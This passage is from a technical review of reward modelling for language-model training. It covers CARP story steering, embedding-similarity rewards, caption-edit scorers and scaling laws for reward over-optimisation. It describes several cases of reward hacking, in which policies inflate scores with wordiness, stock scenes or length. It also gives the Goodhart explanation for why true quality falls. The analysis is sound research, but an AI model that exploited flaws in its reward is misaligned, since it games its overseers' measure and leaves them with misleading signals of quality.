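| GPT-2 with CARP CoOp | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% |

CARP CoOp came first in both columns, and religion was the only topic on which it did worse than GPT-NeoX. Plain CARP did worse than GeDi on character types, where CARP's training data contained no guidance. That GeDi model was trained on the new labels.

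The study was too small to establish all of these differences. It had 36 generators, one for each combination of method and label. If the 1,100 judgements were split evenly among them, each topic figure rests on about 183 judgements and each character figure on about 92. For topics, the difference between CARP CoOp and plain CARP is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 under that assumption, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for character types, where the difference is 17 points with a standard error of about 7. Both standard errors are probably too small, because each person judged 44 segments and one person's judgements may be correlated.

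The test also suited CARP CoOp better than plain CARP. CARP CoOp's reward is the probability of the right class among six, and readers had to choose from the same six. Plain CARP's reward depends only on similarity to one criterion. A story with both a fight and an accident could therefore earn a high reward for fighting from plain CARP, while readers might reasonably label it an accident.

GPT-NeoX was a weak baseline by later standards because its developers had not trained it to follow instructions. One of its "neutral" stories turns into a multiple-choice question about the protagonist's attitude. Outperforming it shows that a small fine-tuned model could be steered more reliably than a large model without fine-tuning in 2022, but is weak evidence about current models.

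Castricato and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound of sorts, because they tested six of the best-separated classes. They expect that training CARP CoOp on all 91 clusters would leave its vectors close to those of the original CARP. They say the extra training rarely does harm, but most of the benefit may depend on choosing a few classes that are easy to tell apart.

### Clear criteria, poor stories

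Readers judged whether they could recognise the criterion, not whether the story was good, so they could recognise a fight even in a badly written story. One of CARP CoOp's sample stories for imagery has a creature with tentacles "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness". The passage is full of description, but "criseness" isn't a word and the passage makes little sense.

The stories may also have become more alike. The researchers print eight fighting stories from the policy trained with CARP CoOp. In five of them someone throws a punch, and in two more someone swings a bat. Two of the eight start from different prompts but end with the narrator recovering his balance and getting away from the attacker. Of the eight fighting stories from the policy trained with plain CARP, four involve the police and one is about a car rolling off a wet road. The policy trained with CARP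 CoOp therefore stayed on the subject, but apparently by repeating a few stock scenes. The study did not measure variety, so it could not detect this.

Castricato and colleagues also report that CARP itself often confused extreme violence with humour in early experiments. They don't explain why. They found a humour cluster but left it out of the final six, so the study doesn't show whether the repair would have fixed the confusion.

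They also warn that the scorer will do badly on subjects missing from its training data. Their example is a dataset in which almost all vampires are male and cisgender. A model trained on it would write and judge stories about other vampires poorly. Licensing restrictions on the Story-Critique dataset kept them from studying its biases. The claim of robustness covers only nine fixed labels and short continuations of ROCStories openings. The study didn't vary the kind of prompt, and it lacked an independent measure of quality to compare with the reward during training, which later studies of over-optimisation rely on.

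*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that did reward quality. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories from an outline and character profiles. The reward model writes an analysis of two continuations and then picks the better one. To compute rewards, the method samples a group of continuations and chooses one at random as a reference. Each continuation that beats the reference gets +1 and each one that loses gets −1, so scores can't bunch in the middle.

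Professional screenwriters had ranked 500 pairs of stories as a test. The reasoning reward model agreed with them on 68.3 per cent of pairs, and one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss agreed on 54.1 per cent. Li and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model and had people compare the policies' stories for 300 new prompts. People preferred the policy trained with the reasoning reward model in 66.8 per cent of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry policy in 20.9 per cent. The two policies also differed in their training recipes, but when both used the same recipe, the reasoning policy's win rate was still 62.7 per cent.

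This is good evidence that a better scorer leads to better stories. It is weaker evidence against scorers trained with the Bradley-Terry loss in general, because this one was barely more accurate than chance. Fein and colleagues got much higher accuracy from the same loss on Reddit stories.

### Embedding similarity as a reward in 2026

Researchers still use the similarity of two vectors as a reward, mostly for tasks where each prompt comes with a reference text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to teach Tibetan to Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They trained an encoder on Tibetan sentences and their Chinese translations, with the other sentences in each batch as negatives, then froze it and used it to compare Qwen3-4B's output with a reference answer.

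CARP compares every story with the same criterion, so the policy can exploit it with one stock scene that scores well on every prompt. This would work poorly with a translation dataset, because a stock sentence would match few of the references.

Zhang and colleagues set the reward to zero if the cosine similarity s is below a threshold τ, and otherwise to (s − τ)/(1 − τ). The policy therefore gets no reward for slightly improving a very poor answer. The threshold corresponds to the minimum quality the policy reached in a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. If τ were 0.55, similarities of 0.60 and 0.80 would give rewards of 0.11 and 0.56.

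A second part of the reward checks which script the output is in. The encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so the researchers worried that a mixture of the two could score well. The check only adds a bonus of 1 to a similarity reward with a weight of 1.5, although they describe it as a hard constraint. A mixed answer with a similarity reward of 0.9 would therefore get 1.35, more than the 1.30 for a clean answer with a similarity reward of 0.2.

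During reinforcement learning on about 90,000 examples, the average similarity of the translations rose from 0.559 to 0.716. The policy was trained to increase this score, so the rise alone doesn't show that the translations improved. BLEU, a separate measure based on shared word sequences, also rose, from 0.395 to 0.452.

Supervised training on all the same data did much better on both measures, with a similarity of 0.828 and a BLEU score of 0.601. GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred the supervised model's translations by 59.2 to 33.5 per cent. For Tibetan headlines, where many answers can be right, it preferred the reinforcement-learning model by 51.2 to 35.1 per cent. Supervised training reached a higher similarity in both tasks, so the policy had evidently not maximised this reward, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it did.

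Zhang and colleagues mainly claim that their method preserves the model's existing abilities. After translation training, the reinforcement-learning model scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test and the supervised model scored 41.8. On unfamiliar Chinese text, the average loss per token rose by 0.24 with reinforcement learning and by 0.64 with supervised training. But the supervised runs used a learning rate 40 times as high and went through the data three times instead of once, which could explain some of the difference. These tests also measure how the policy, rather than the encoder, behaves on unfamiliar text. For the encoder, the researchers report only a small check on sentence pairs with different degrees of similarity.

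Another run combined the encoder's similarity with BLEU in the reward but left out the script check. The policy often mixed the two languages, and its average similarity fell to 0.231, compared with 0.618 for the same combination with the check. Zhang and colleagues had introduced the check to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. However, a policy that had exploited the encoder would have a high similarity, so this run looks more like a breakdown in training. The threshold may have made recovery harder, because all answers below it get the same similarity reward of zero.

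*Improving Code Translation with Syntax-Guided and Semantic-aware Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the problem of bunched scores more directly. It describes an encoder trained with the InfoNCE loss to compare a program with its translation into another programming language. The method subtracts the average similarity of all candidate translations from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Three candidates with similarities of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 then get −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as would candidates with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This gives training a clear signal however tightly the scores bunch, but if the small differences are noise, it amplifies that noise.

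Policies also continue to exploit similarity rewards. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a multilingual ranking model's relevance scores could raise its scores by being wordy. The remedy was to add safeguards for length, repetition and language. In *DP-RFT* (2026), a method for generating synthetic versions of private text, a policy learned to imitate medical abstracts. When the reward was embedding similarity alone, the synthetic abstracts became more similar to the real ones but notably less useful for their intended task.

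## Scorers trained on captions and their altered copies

CARP's in-batch negatives were critiques of other passages, and a scorer can reject many of those by topic alone. Choosing different negatives can make a scorer learn something other than topic, still without anyone ranking responses. Overlapping groups of researchers tried this in two 2026 studies, first with web text and then with image captions. The caption study also derives mathematically what a scorer learns from a given set of negatives.

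### Real continuations against borrowed ones

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained text scorers on web pages about mathematics. They cut the pages into passages of 1,536 tokens and used the first 512 tokens of each as a prompt. For each prompt, the real continuation is the preferred response, and the continuations of the other passages in the batch are the negatives. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons for the Bradley-Terry loss. The training set had 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages.

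One motive was to reduce the cost of labels, though labels from a language model are already cheap. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o could write and judge all 340,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for about $2,200.

On RewardBench 2, training raised the accuracy of a scorer built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 7.7 percentage points, and by 16.1 points on the maths questions. The scorer still reached only 36.2 per cent, compared with an average of about 26 per cent for the same model with an untrained scoring layer. The best scorer, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 57.0 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 74.7 per cent.

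According to the project page for *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, the overall gain shrinks from 7.7 points to 0.8 if the cut always falls between sentences. Fan and colleagues think that cutting in mid-sentence makes the negatives harder to reject. A broken sentence also lets the scorer check precisely whether the next words complete it.

The loss has a second term that penalises the square of every score, which keeps the scores close to zero. Without this term, Best-of-N performance on school maths problems peaked at a small N, then got worse as N grew, and eventually fell below that of choosing an answer at random.

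Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen-based scorer for reinforcement learning with GRPO. A small Llama policy's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 26.8 to 42.0 per cent. But when the researchers repeated the run with an untrained scoring layer on the same Qwen model, accuracy rose to 39.9 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on anything the scorer had learned from web text. The 42.0 and 39.9 figures are each the highest test accuracy over five epochs, so they don't show whether accuracy later declined.

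### Captions with one fact changed

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, applied the idea to pictures. They started from 70,000 human-written captions for web images and used a short program to make false copies. It usually replaces a colour, number, size or position word, so that a red fence becomes a blue one. It makes other copies by attaching the end of a different caption or by shuffling sentences and dropping some. A few negatives are captions of other pictures. The program takes ten seconds on one processor core to make 22,000 pairs.

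The scorer is a small addition to Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, which reads pictures and text together. At each layer, Qwen3-VL computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers, for every token. The researchers froze the model and averaged the hidden states of the caption's tokens at one layer. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that average. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum, called a linear head, which has 2,048 weights for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

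Li and colleagues tested layers on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark with human labels, and found that the best one was four layers below the top in the 2B model and twelve below in the 8B and 32B models. Preference labels therefore influenced the design, though not the training.

During training, the researchers divide the pairs into groups of eight and compare every caption in a group with every false copy in it, which makes 64 comparisons per group. Each copy remains paired with its own picture. Eight of the comparisons compare a caption with its own altered copy, and the other 56 require the scorer to rank a real caption of one picture above a false caption of another. Each comparison uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the score difference multiplied by β = 0.1 (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty).

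The 32B head agreed with the labels on 72.4 per cent of pairs in VL-RewardBench, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the layer. GPT-4o agreed on 65.8 per cent, but it was an old model by then. A tougher comparison is with the 32B Qwen3-VL itself, prompted to judge the two responses in words. The researchers tried this on one benchmark, where the prompted model scored 64.6 per cent and the head scored 59.9.

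### The ideal score

Call a picture paired with a caption an item, and suppose the scorer's architecture lets it give any number to any item. The score that minimises the loss then has a simple formula. Let P(a) be the probability that a randomly drawn positive is item a, and Q(a) the probability that a randomly drawn negative is item a.

1. Take two items, a and b. If positives and negatives are drawn independently, a appears as the positive and b as the negative with probability P(a)·Q(b). The reverse happens with probability P(b)·Q(a).
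2. The loss treats σ(β(s(a) − s(b))) as the predicted probability that a is the positive. As with any loss of this kind, the best prediction is the true frequency.
3. The true odds are P(a)·Q(b) to P(b)·Q(a). Taking logarithms gives β(s(a) − s(b)) = log[P(a)/Q(a)] − log[P(b)/Q(b)].
4. One formula satisfies this for every pair of items at once: s(a) = (1/β) · log[P(a)/Q(a)] + C, where C is a constant.

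Each negative keeps the picture of its positive, so pictures are equally common on both sides and their frequencies cancel. What remains is the probability of the caption, given the picture, among positives and among negatives:

ideal score = (1/β) · log[ p(caption | picture) / q(caption | picture) ] + C

If a caption has probability 0.02 among the positives for its picture and 0.005 among the negatives, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.386. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 13.9, with C set to zero.

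We can check this with a second caption that has probability 0.01 both as a positive and as a negative, and so a score of 0. The probability that the first caption is the positive and the second the negative is proportional to 0.02 × 0.01, and the probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.01 × 0.005. The first caption is then the positive in 80 per cent of the pairs that contain both, which matches σ(0.1 × 13.9) = 0.80.

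A caption with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005 also scores 13.9, so being rare doesn't in itself lower a caption's score. The formula doesn't account for how serious an error is, either. Suppose the program often changes colours but rarely invents an object. A caption with the wrong colour might have probability 0.001 among positives and 0.01 among negatives, for a score of −23. A caption that invents a dog might have probability 0.0001 among both, for a score of 0. The invented dog is arguably the worse mistake, but that caption scores higher because the program rarely produces such errors.

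Most comparisons are between different pictures, so the constant C is the same for all pictures. The ideal scorer therefore can't shift its scores by a different amount for each picture without changing the loss, unlike an ordinary preference reward model, which can do so for each prompt.

### Where the formula stops applying

Li and colleagues give several reasons why a trained head won't match the formula. One is that step 1 of the derivation assumes independent draws, and this assumption fails in the 8 comparisons of a caption with its own copy. These comparisons make up 12.5 per cent of the loss, enough to move the optimum. In the paper's example, the two possible captions have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the program always swaps one for the other. The formula gives a score difference of log 16, or 2.77, at β = 1. Including the dependent comparisons lowers it to log 11, or 2.40.

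The formula also requires that every caption can occur as both a positive and a negative. A caption borrowed from another picture may never occur as a positive for the current one. Its ratio is then zero and its ideal score is minus infinity, so the loss has no finite optimum. In practice, the limited head and a penalty on large weights keep the scores finite.

A linear head can't represent an arbitrary function of picture and caption either. Each comparison has a difference vector, the positive's average hidden state minus the negative's. With a fixed penalty on the squared weights, the best head is proportional to a weighted average of these vectors, with more weight on pairs the head is still more likely to misorder. The head therefore picks up whatever tends to separate positives from negatives in the hidden states, including features the researchers didn't intend. This account is approximate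 because the researchers used the AdamW optimiser, which doesn't minimise exactly that penalised objective.

### Topic and accuracy

The formula shows why captions from other pictures make poor negatives. If every negative is a random caption from the collection, the ideal score, as with InfoNCE, measures how much more common a caption is for this picture than in general. A false caption can score as high by this measure as a true one.

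Suppose that 60 per cent of the captions people would write for a picture of a horse are about horses, compared with 2 per cent of captions in the whole collection, and that 90 per cent of captions are accurate whatever their subject. An accurate horse caption then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 among the positives and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 among the negatives, a ratio of 30. For an inaccurate horse caption, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.002, and the ratio is also 30. The accuracy factor cancels in each ratio, so the ideal scorer gives both captions the same score, which is 34.0 at β = 0.1.

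If each negative is the positive with its accuracy reversed and its subject unchanged, the accurate version is the positive in 90 per cent of comparisons, because nine in ten originals are accurate. The loss is lowest when the scorer predicts this 90 per cent probability, which puts the accurate caption log(9)/β = 22.0 points ahead. A scorer at this minimum still ranks the accurate version higher when the collection contains errors, provided that more than half of the originals are accurate.

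This example is simplified from the paper, with numbers added, and real edits change more than accuracy. A caption about a purple horse is improbable even without the picture, so a head could learn to spot odd captions and ignore the image. Li and colleagues tested for this with edits that left the caption true. The 2B head preferred the original 51 per cent of the time, about chance, which suggests that it wasn't merely detecting edits. A judge that compared the probabilities Qwen3-VL gave the two texts preferred the original 91 per cent of the time. The 8B head preferred the original only 29 per cent of the time, which the paper does not explain.

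### Near-perfect training accuracy

The table gives results for the 2B model with different negatives. The last row is the judge that compares text probabilities, with no training.

| Negatives | Part trained | Accuracy on similar held-out pairs | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of other pictures | Whole model | 99% | 55.9% |
| Mixed edits | Whole model | not given | 58.2% |
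| Mixed edits | Linear head | 92% | 68.2% |
| One detail changed | Linear head | 82.0% | 67.3% |
| Three details changed | Linear head | 97.3% | 67.3% |
| All such details changed | Linear head | 99.6% | 68.1% |
| None | Nothing | – | 56.3% |

The scorer trained on other pictures' captions learned its task almost perfectly but ended up slightly below the untrained model on the benchmark. That fits the argument about topics, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The fair comparison is with the scorer trained on mixed edits when the whole model is trained, and the difference there is only 2.3 points. Most or all of it seems to come from the safety and bias category, where the scorer trained on other captions got 22.4 per cent and the one trained on mixed edits got 45.1. That category holds about 11 per cent of the pairs, so the gap lowers the overall score by about 2.4 points. The two kinds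 of negative therefore did about equally well on the other categories. Li and colleagues attribute results in the safety and bias category to response length.

An experiment with generated pictures avoids the problem of length. The researchers changed one detail in a prompt and had an image generator draw both versions from the same random seed. A head trained on these pairs agreed with the labels on 56.0 per cent of the picture comparisons in a benchmark. A head trained on unrelated pictures agreed on 52.7 per cent, and always guessing the more common label would score 53.2 per cent. With 1,000 comparisons, the difference between the heads is about one and a half standard errors. The mathematical case against borrowed negatives is therefore stronger than the experimental one. Fan and colleagues did get some benefit from borrowed continuations, but in text where the scorer could check how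 a broken sentence continued.

High training accuracy did not indicate a better benchmark score among the linear heads either. Changing every colour, number, size and position word makes the false copies much easier to detect than changing one, but it changed the benchmark score by no more than a point. Li and colleagues also trained heads with 540 combinations of learning rate, β and weight penalty. All 540 ordered at least 99.5 per cent of pairs correctly on data like their training set, and choosing among them by results on unfamiliar data changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 percentage points.

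The choice of training pairs clearly affected how well a head scored on hallucinations, but made little difference on Multimodal RewardBench. The researchers ranked the edits by how far each lowered CLIP's similarity between picture and caption, then trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the large-drop head scored 59.7 per cent and the small-drop head 60.3. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, which test whether a scorer prefers the response that doesn't describe things missing from the picture, the large-drop head scored 72.0 and the small-drop head 78.4. With 749 pairs, that 6.4-point difference is nearly three standard errors. The large-drop head did better on reasoning, scoring 63.4 against 56.8, but with 317 pairs that difference could be chance.

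In a repeat on the 4B model, the head trained on edits that CLIP could detect scored 76.5 per cent on judging hallucination, against 72.1 per cent for the other head. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43 per cent of the pairs the edit comes after that point. The split therefore also separated early edits from late ones, and their position may explain some of the difference.

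### Length and authorship as shortcuts

Length is a common shortcut in reward models that learn from human labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* groups it with agreeable tone and sycophancy as features that correlate with human preferences in the training data and that a scorer can reward instead of quality. Li and colleagues tried to rule out this shortcut when they built their false copies. About two thirds of the copies have exactly as many words as the original, and across the whole set they are about 5 per cent shorter on average.

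Both heads still learned to use length, but in opposite directions. The 2B head's scores correlated with response length at −0.57 and the 8B head's at +0.44, although both learned from the same kinds of edit. On the safety and bias category, the 2B head scored 99.8 per cent and the 8B head 18.7 per cent. This one category puts the 2B head ahead on the whole benchmark, 70.8 to 65.9, but the 8B head leads 65.8 to 60.2 on the five categories the researchers consider informative.

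Giving each caption and its altered copy the same length affects only the 8 comparisons between them. The other 56 are between captions of different pictures, which usually differ in length, and the loss does not force the weight on length to zero. The sign of that weight can then depend on how a particular model represents length alongside other features.

Authorship gives a scorer a stronger shortcut. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to the policy's own captions for the same pictures. The human captions are probably more accurate, so these pairs provide preference labels without further annotation. The head scored 36.0 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, where chance is 50. When it chose among 16 captions from a policy, its choices contained more hallucinations than randomly chosen captions in all four settings tested.

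The researchers attribute this result to the head having learned to distinguish human writing from model writing. Both responses in the benchmark come from models, so the response the head scored as more human was more often the worse one. Xia and colleagues had found much the same failure with stories when they used human texts as positives and ordinary machine-written texts as negatives. When both texts have the same author, the head cannot use authorship as a cue. A head trained on the policy's captions and altered copies of them scored 68.9 per cent, about the same as one trained on human captions and their altered copies.

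### Choosing among sixteen captions

Li and colleagues used the heads for Best-of-N with N = 16. The 2B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL served as policies, and each described two sets of 500 pictures from COCO, a collection in which annotators have marked the objects. The measure was CHAIR, which here is the share of captions that mention at least one object missing from the picture.

Averaged over the four combinations, 37 per cent of captions mentioned an absent object when the policy wrote a single caption by always taking the most likely next token. The figure was 39 per cent for a random choice among the 16 samples and 40 per cent for the 8B head's choice. A perfect selector would have reduced it to about 8 per cent. The head's selection therefore brought no improvement, even though the samples usually included a much better caption.

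Every scorer could still detect planted errors, ranking each of the policy's captions above a copy with one error at least 93 per cent of the time. But the margin was small compared with the differences between the 16 captions, which vary in much more than one detail. The training edits may also have been the wrong kind for this task, since they mostly change colours, numbers, sizes and positions. CHAIR counts mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and only the spliced and borrowed captions regularly add those.

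The heads were more useful on 500 hard questions about pictures. The 8B policy was often confidently wrong, and its most common answer was right 66.8 per cent of the time. The 2B head's choices were right 77.6 per cent of the time and the 8B head's 74.0 per cent, although the 8B head scores higher on VL-RewardBench. The answer to which the untrained 2B model gave the highest probability was right 76.0 per cent of the time, so training the head added little.

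### Learning from the policy's own errors

If a scorer learns to recognise whatever produced its negatives, one meant to rank a policy's responses should be trained on negatives from that policy. Li and colleagues therefore kept the linear head but replaced the training pairs. They automatically checked the 16 responses to each prompt, comparing answers with an answer key and captions with COCO's object lists, and paired a correct response with a wrong one to the same prompt. This gave 3,462 pairs, about 30 per cent of them captions and the rest answers to questions. The checks need no preference labels, but they do need answer keys and object lists.

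When the retrained head chose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object fell to about 32 per cent, 5.1 points below the share for the policy's single caption (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). The head's training pairs came from the same pools of captions that it then ranked, so a second run, which held out one of the two picture sets for testing, is more convincing. On that set, the reduction was 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9). The head had still trained on captions of other COCO pictures, so the second run shows that it works on new pictures but doesn't test it on a new task.

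Li and colleagues used CHAIR both to label the training pairs and to measure the result. The captions mention fewer objects from COCO's list that are absent from the image, but they may contain as many errors of other kinds, or contain less detail. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a test with an independent measure.

The same head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9 to 61.5 per cent overall and from 76.9 to 68.8 per cent on the hallucination pairs, even though the responses it chose contained fewer hallucinations than before. The benchmark compares responses from other models, and most of the new training pairs were about correct answers to questions. According to the paper's abstract, scores fell on every reward benchmark, but its detailed results include a small rise on one reasoning test, from 53.3 to 54.0.

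The fall may also be avoidable. When the researchers continued training the 4B model's existing head on 2,400 checked pairs, its VL-RewardBench score rose from 68.0 to 69.0. They don't report how well that head chooses captions.

The method also helped with generated pictures. Qwen-Image, an image generator, drew 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether each picture had the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. A picture chosen at random passed 76.5 per cent of the time. Choosing with a head trained on 3,000 pairs of checked pictures raised that rate by 5.4 points (interval 0.5 to 10.3). The 2B head trained on altered captions did 6.5 points worse than random.

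### One round of DPO

Li and colleagues also used their scorers to train the 2B model with a single round of DPO. They compared three sets of pairs made from the model's own responses. In the first set, the automatic checks determined which response was better. The second paired the response that the 8B head scored highest with the one it scored lowest, and the third paired two responses at random.

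Before training, 44.6 per cent of the policy's captions mentioned an absent object. This fell to 41.4 per cent after training on the checked pairs, 39.0 on the head's pairs and 41.2 on the random pairs. A random ordering carries no information about quality, so most of the improvement can't be credited to the scorer. The head's pairs also made captions 7 per cent shorter, which leaves less room for absent objects. As a share of all objects mentioned, absent ones fell from 8.3 per cent to 7.3 with the checked pairs, 7.9 with the head's pairs and 8.2 with the random pairs.

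The study didn't use the heads as a reward in full reinforcement learning. The DPO round used pairs fixed in advance, so the policy had no chance to generate new captions, have them scored and shift towards the ones that a head overrates.

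## The standard preference reward model under optimisation pressure

Most reward models used in RLHF learn from ranked responses to the same prompt. Developers take a trained language model and replace its output layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with a linear head that gives one number. If h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and response, and w is the head's list of weights, then

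score(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Li and colleagues froze the network behind their caption scorer and trained only the head. Preference training with the Bradley-Terry loss usually updates the whole network, so the hidden states also change to separate preferred responses from rejected ones.

### Preference training as contrastive learning

The Bradley-Terry loss is InfoNCE with two candidates, so it is contrastive in form. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, reach the same loss from mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another:

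1. Treat the preferred responses as samples from one language model and the rejected responses as samples from another.
2. Aim to raise the policy's mutual information with the first model and lower it with the second.
3. Mutual information can't be computed directly here, so use a standard lower bound with a trainable function T. The bound is the average of T over matched samples, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(T) over samples paired at random.
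4. Estimate the second average from a half-and-half mixture of preferred and rejected responses. With one response of each kind, the quantity to maximise becomes log σ(T_preferred − T_rejected), up to a constant.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed, and T is the reward model. If T is the log of a probability ratio, the same expression leads to DPO. The step to DPO also changes the ratio's denominator from the preferred-response model to the starting model, which substitution alone would not do.

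The result is useless as an estimate of mutual information, because the logarithm of a sigmoid is always negative and mutual information never is. The derivation does help explain what the score means. If preferred and rejected responses were independent samples from two models, the ideal score would be the logarithm of a ratio of frequencies, as it was for the caption scorer, plus an arbitrary shift for each prompt. A response found in neither group has no such ratio, so the loss does not determine its score, and reinforcement learning can lead a policy to such responses. Real preference data fit this picture only roughly, because a labeller usually sees two responses from similar sources and then decides which to prefer.

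Lv and colleagues also conclude that RLHF can only amplify abilities the starting model already has. In their account, the preferred-response model is a reweighted version of the starting model, so an answer that starts with zero probability also ends with zero probability, as the formula for the optimal policy also implies. But a language model's output layer gives every token some probability above zero, so by this definition every model already has the ability to give every answer. In practice, whether RLHF makes an answer likely depends on how rare it is at the start and how much the reward multiplies its probability.

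### The 2022 experiment with a gold reward model

Testing how much optimisation a reward model can withstand requires a trusted measure of quality throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers set aside 10 per cent of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

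They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. For Best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone, as log N − (N − 1)/N. It is 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Two formulas fitted the gold scores, with the starting policy's score set to zero:

Best-of-N: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

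Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down (this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty). The researchers chose the Best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it still held.

The Best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 6.25 nats, or about N = 1,400. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, which means sampling about 200 billion responses. The compute required therefore limits Best-of-N long before it can erase the gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

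Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than Best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the small model's own score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

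Results on individual prompts can be much less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter scorer picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 responses, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it rated far above the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole. The gold model gave this 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the gold score is also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Gao and colleagues note that their method captures the gap between a scorer and its labels, but not the gap between labels and what people want.

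### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues connect the curves with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose first that the scorer's output is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then raises both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80 per cent of any rise in the score comes from quality. The gold score therefore grows more slowly than the scorer's, but it never falls.

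Noise alone does not explain the fall in the gold score. The researchers attribute it mainly to responses outside the training data, where the relation between score and quality no longer holds. Their example, like Zhao's, is a scorer that keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They associate α with the noise and β with this second failure.

Larger scorers had smaller values of β. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted scorers of every size, so the benefit of size came entirely through β. For example, with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak gold score from 7 nats to 20 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

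The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher score from the small reward model at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

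Collecting new labels during training should help more. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances add up, dividing a run into k stages and retraining the reward model for each adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. This formula is calculated from fitted curves, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier recommended working in such stages.

### How much preference data helps

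With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size in the 2022 experiment did little better than chance. Training on the same data repeatedly barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes over them gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, all the models improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

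Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They derive it from a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The expected best of n such draws grows as the square root of log n. A policy that knows only the responses in M comparisons can choose among at most 2M of them, and a limited K restricts its choice further.

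In this idealised model, the useful KL divergence grows with log M, where M is the amount of data. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, and going further risks over-optimising.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each scorer, the researchers recorded the highest gold score it reached in Best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For the smallest scorer, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this score, and log M explained 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels, log M fitted that scorer's results very slightly better. These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

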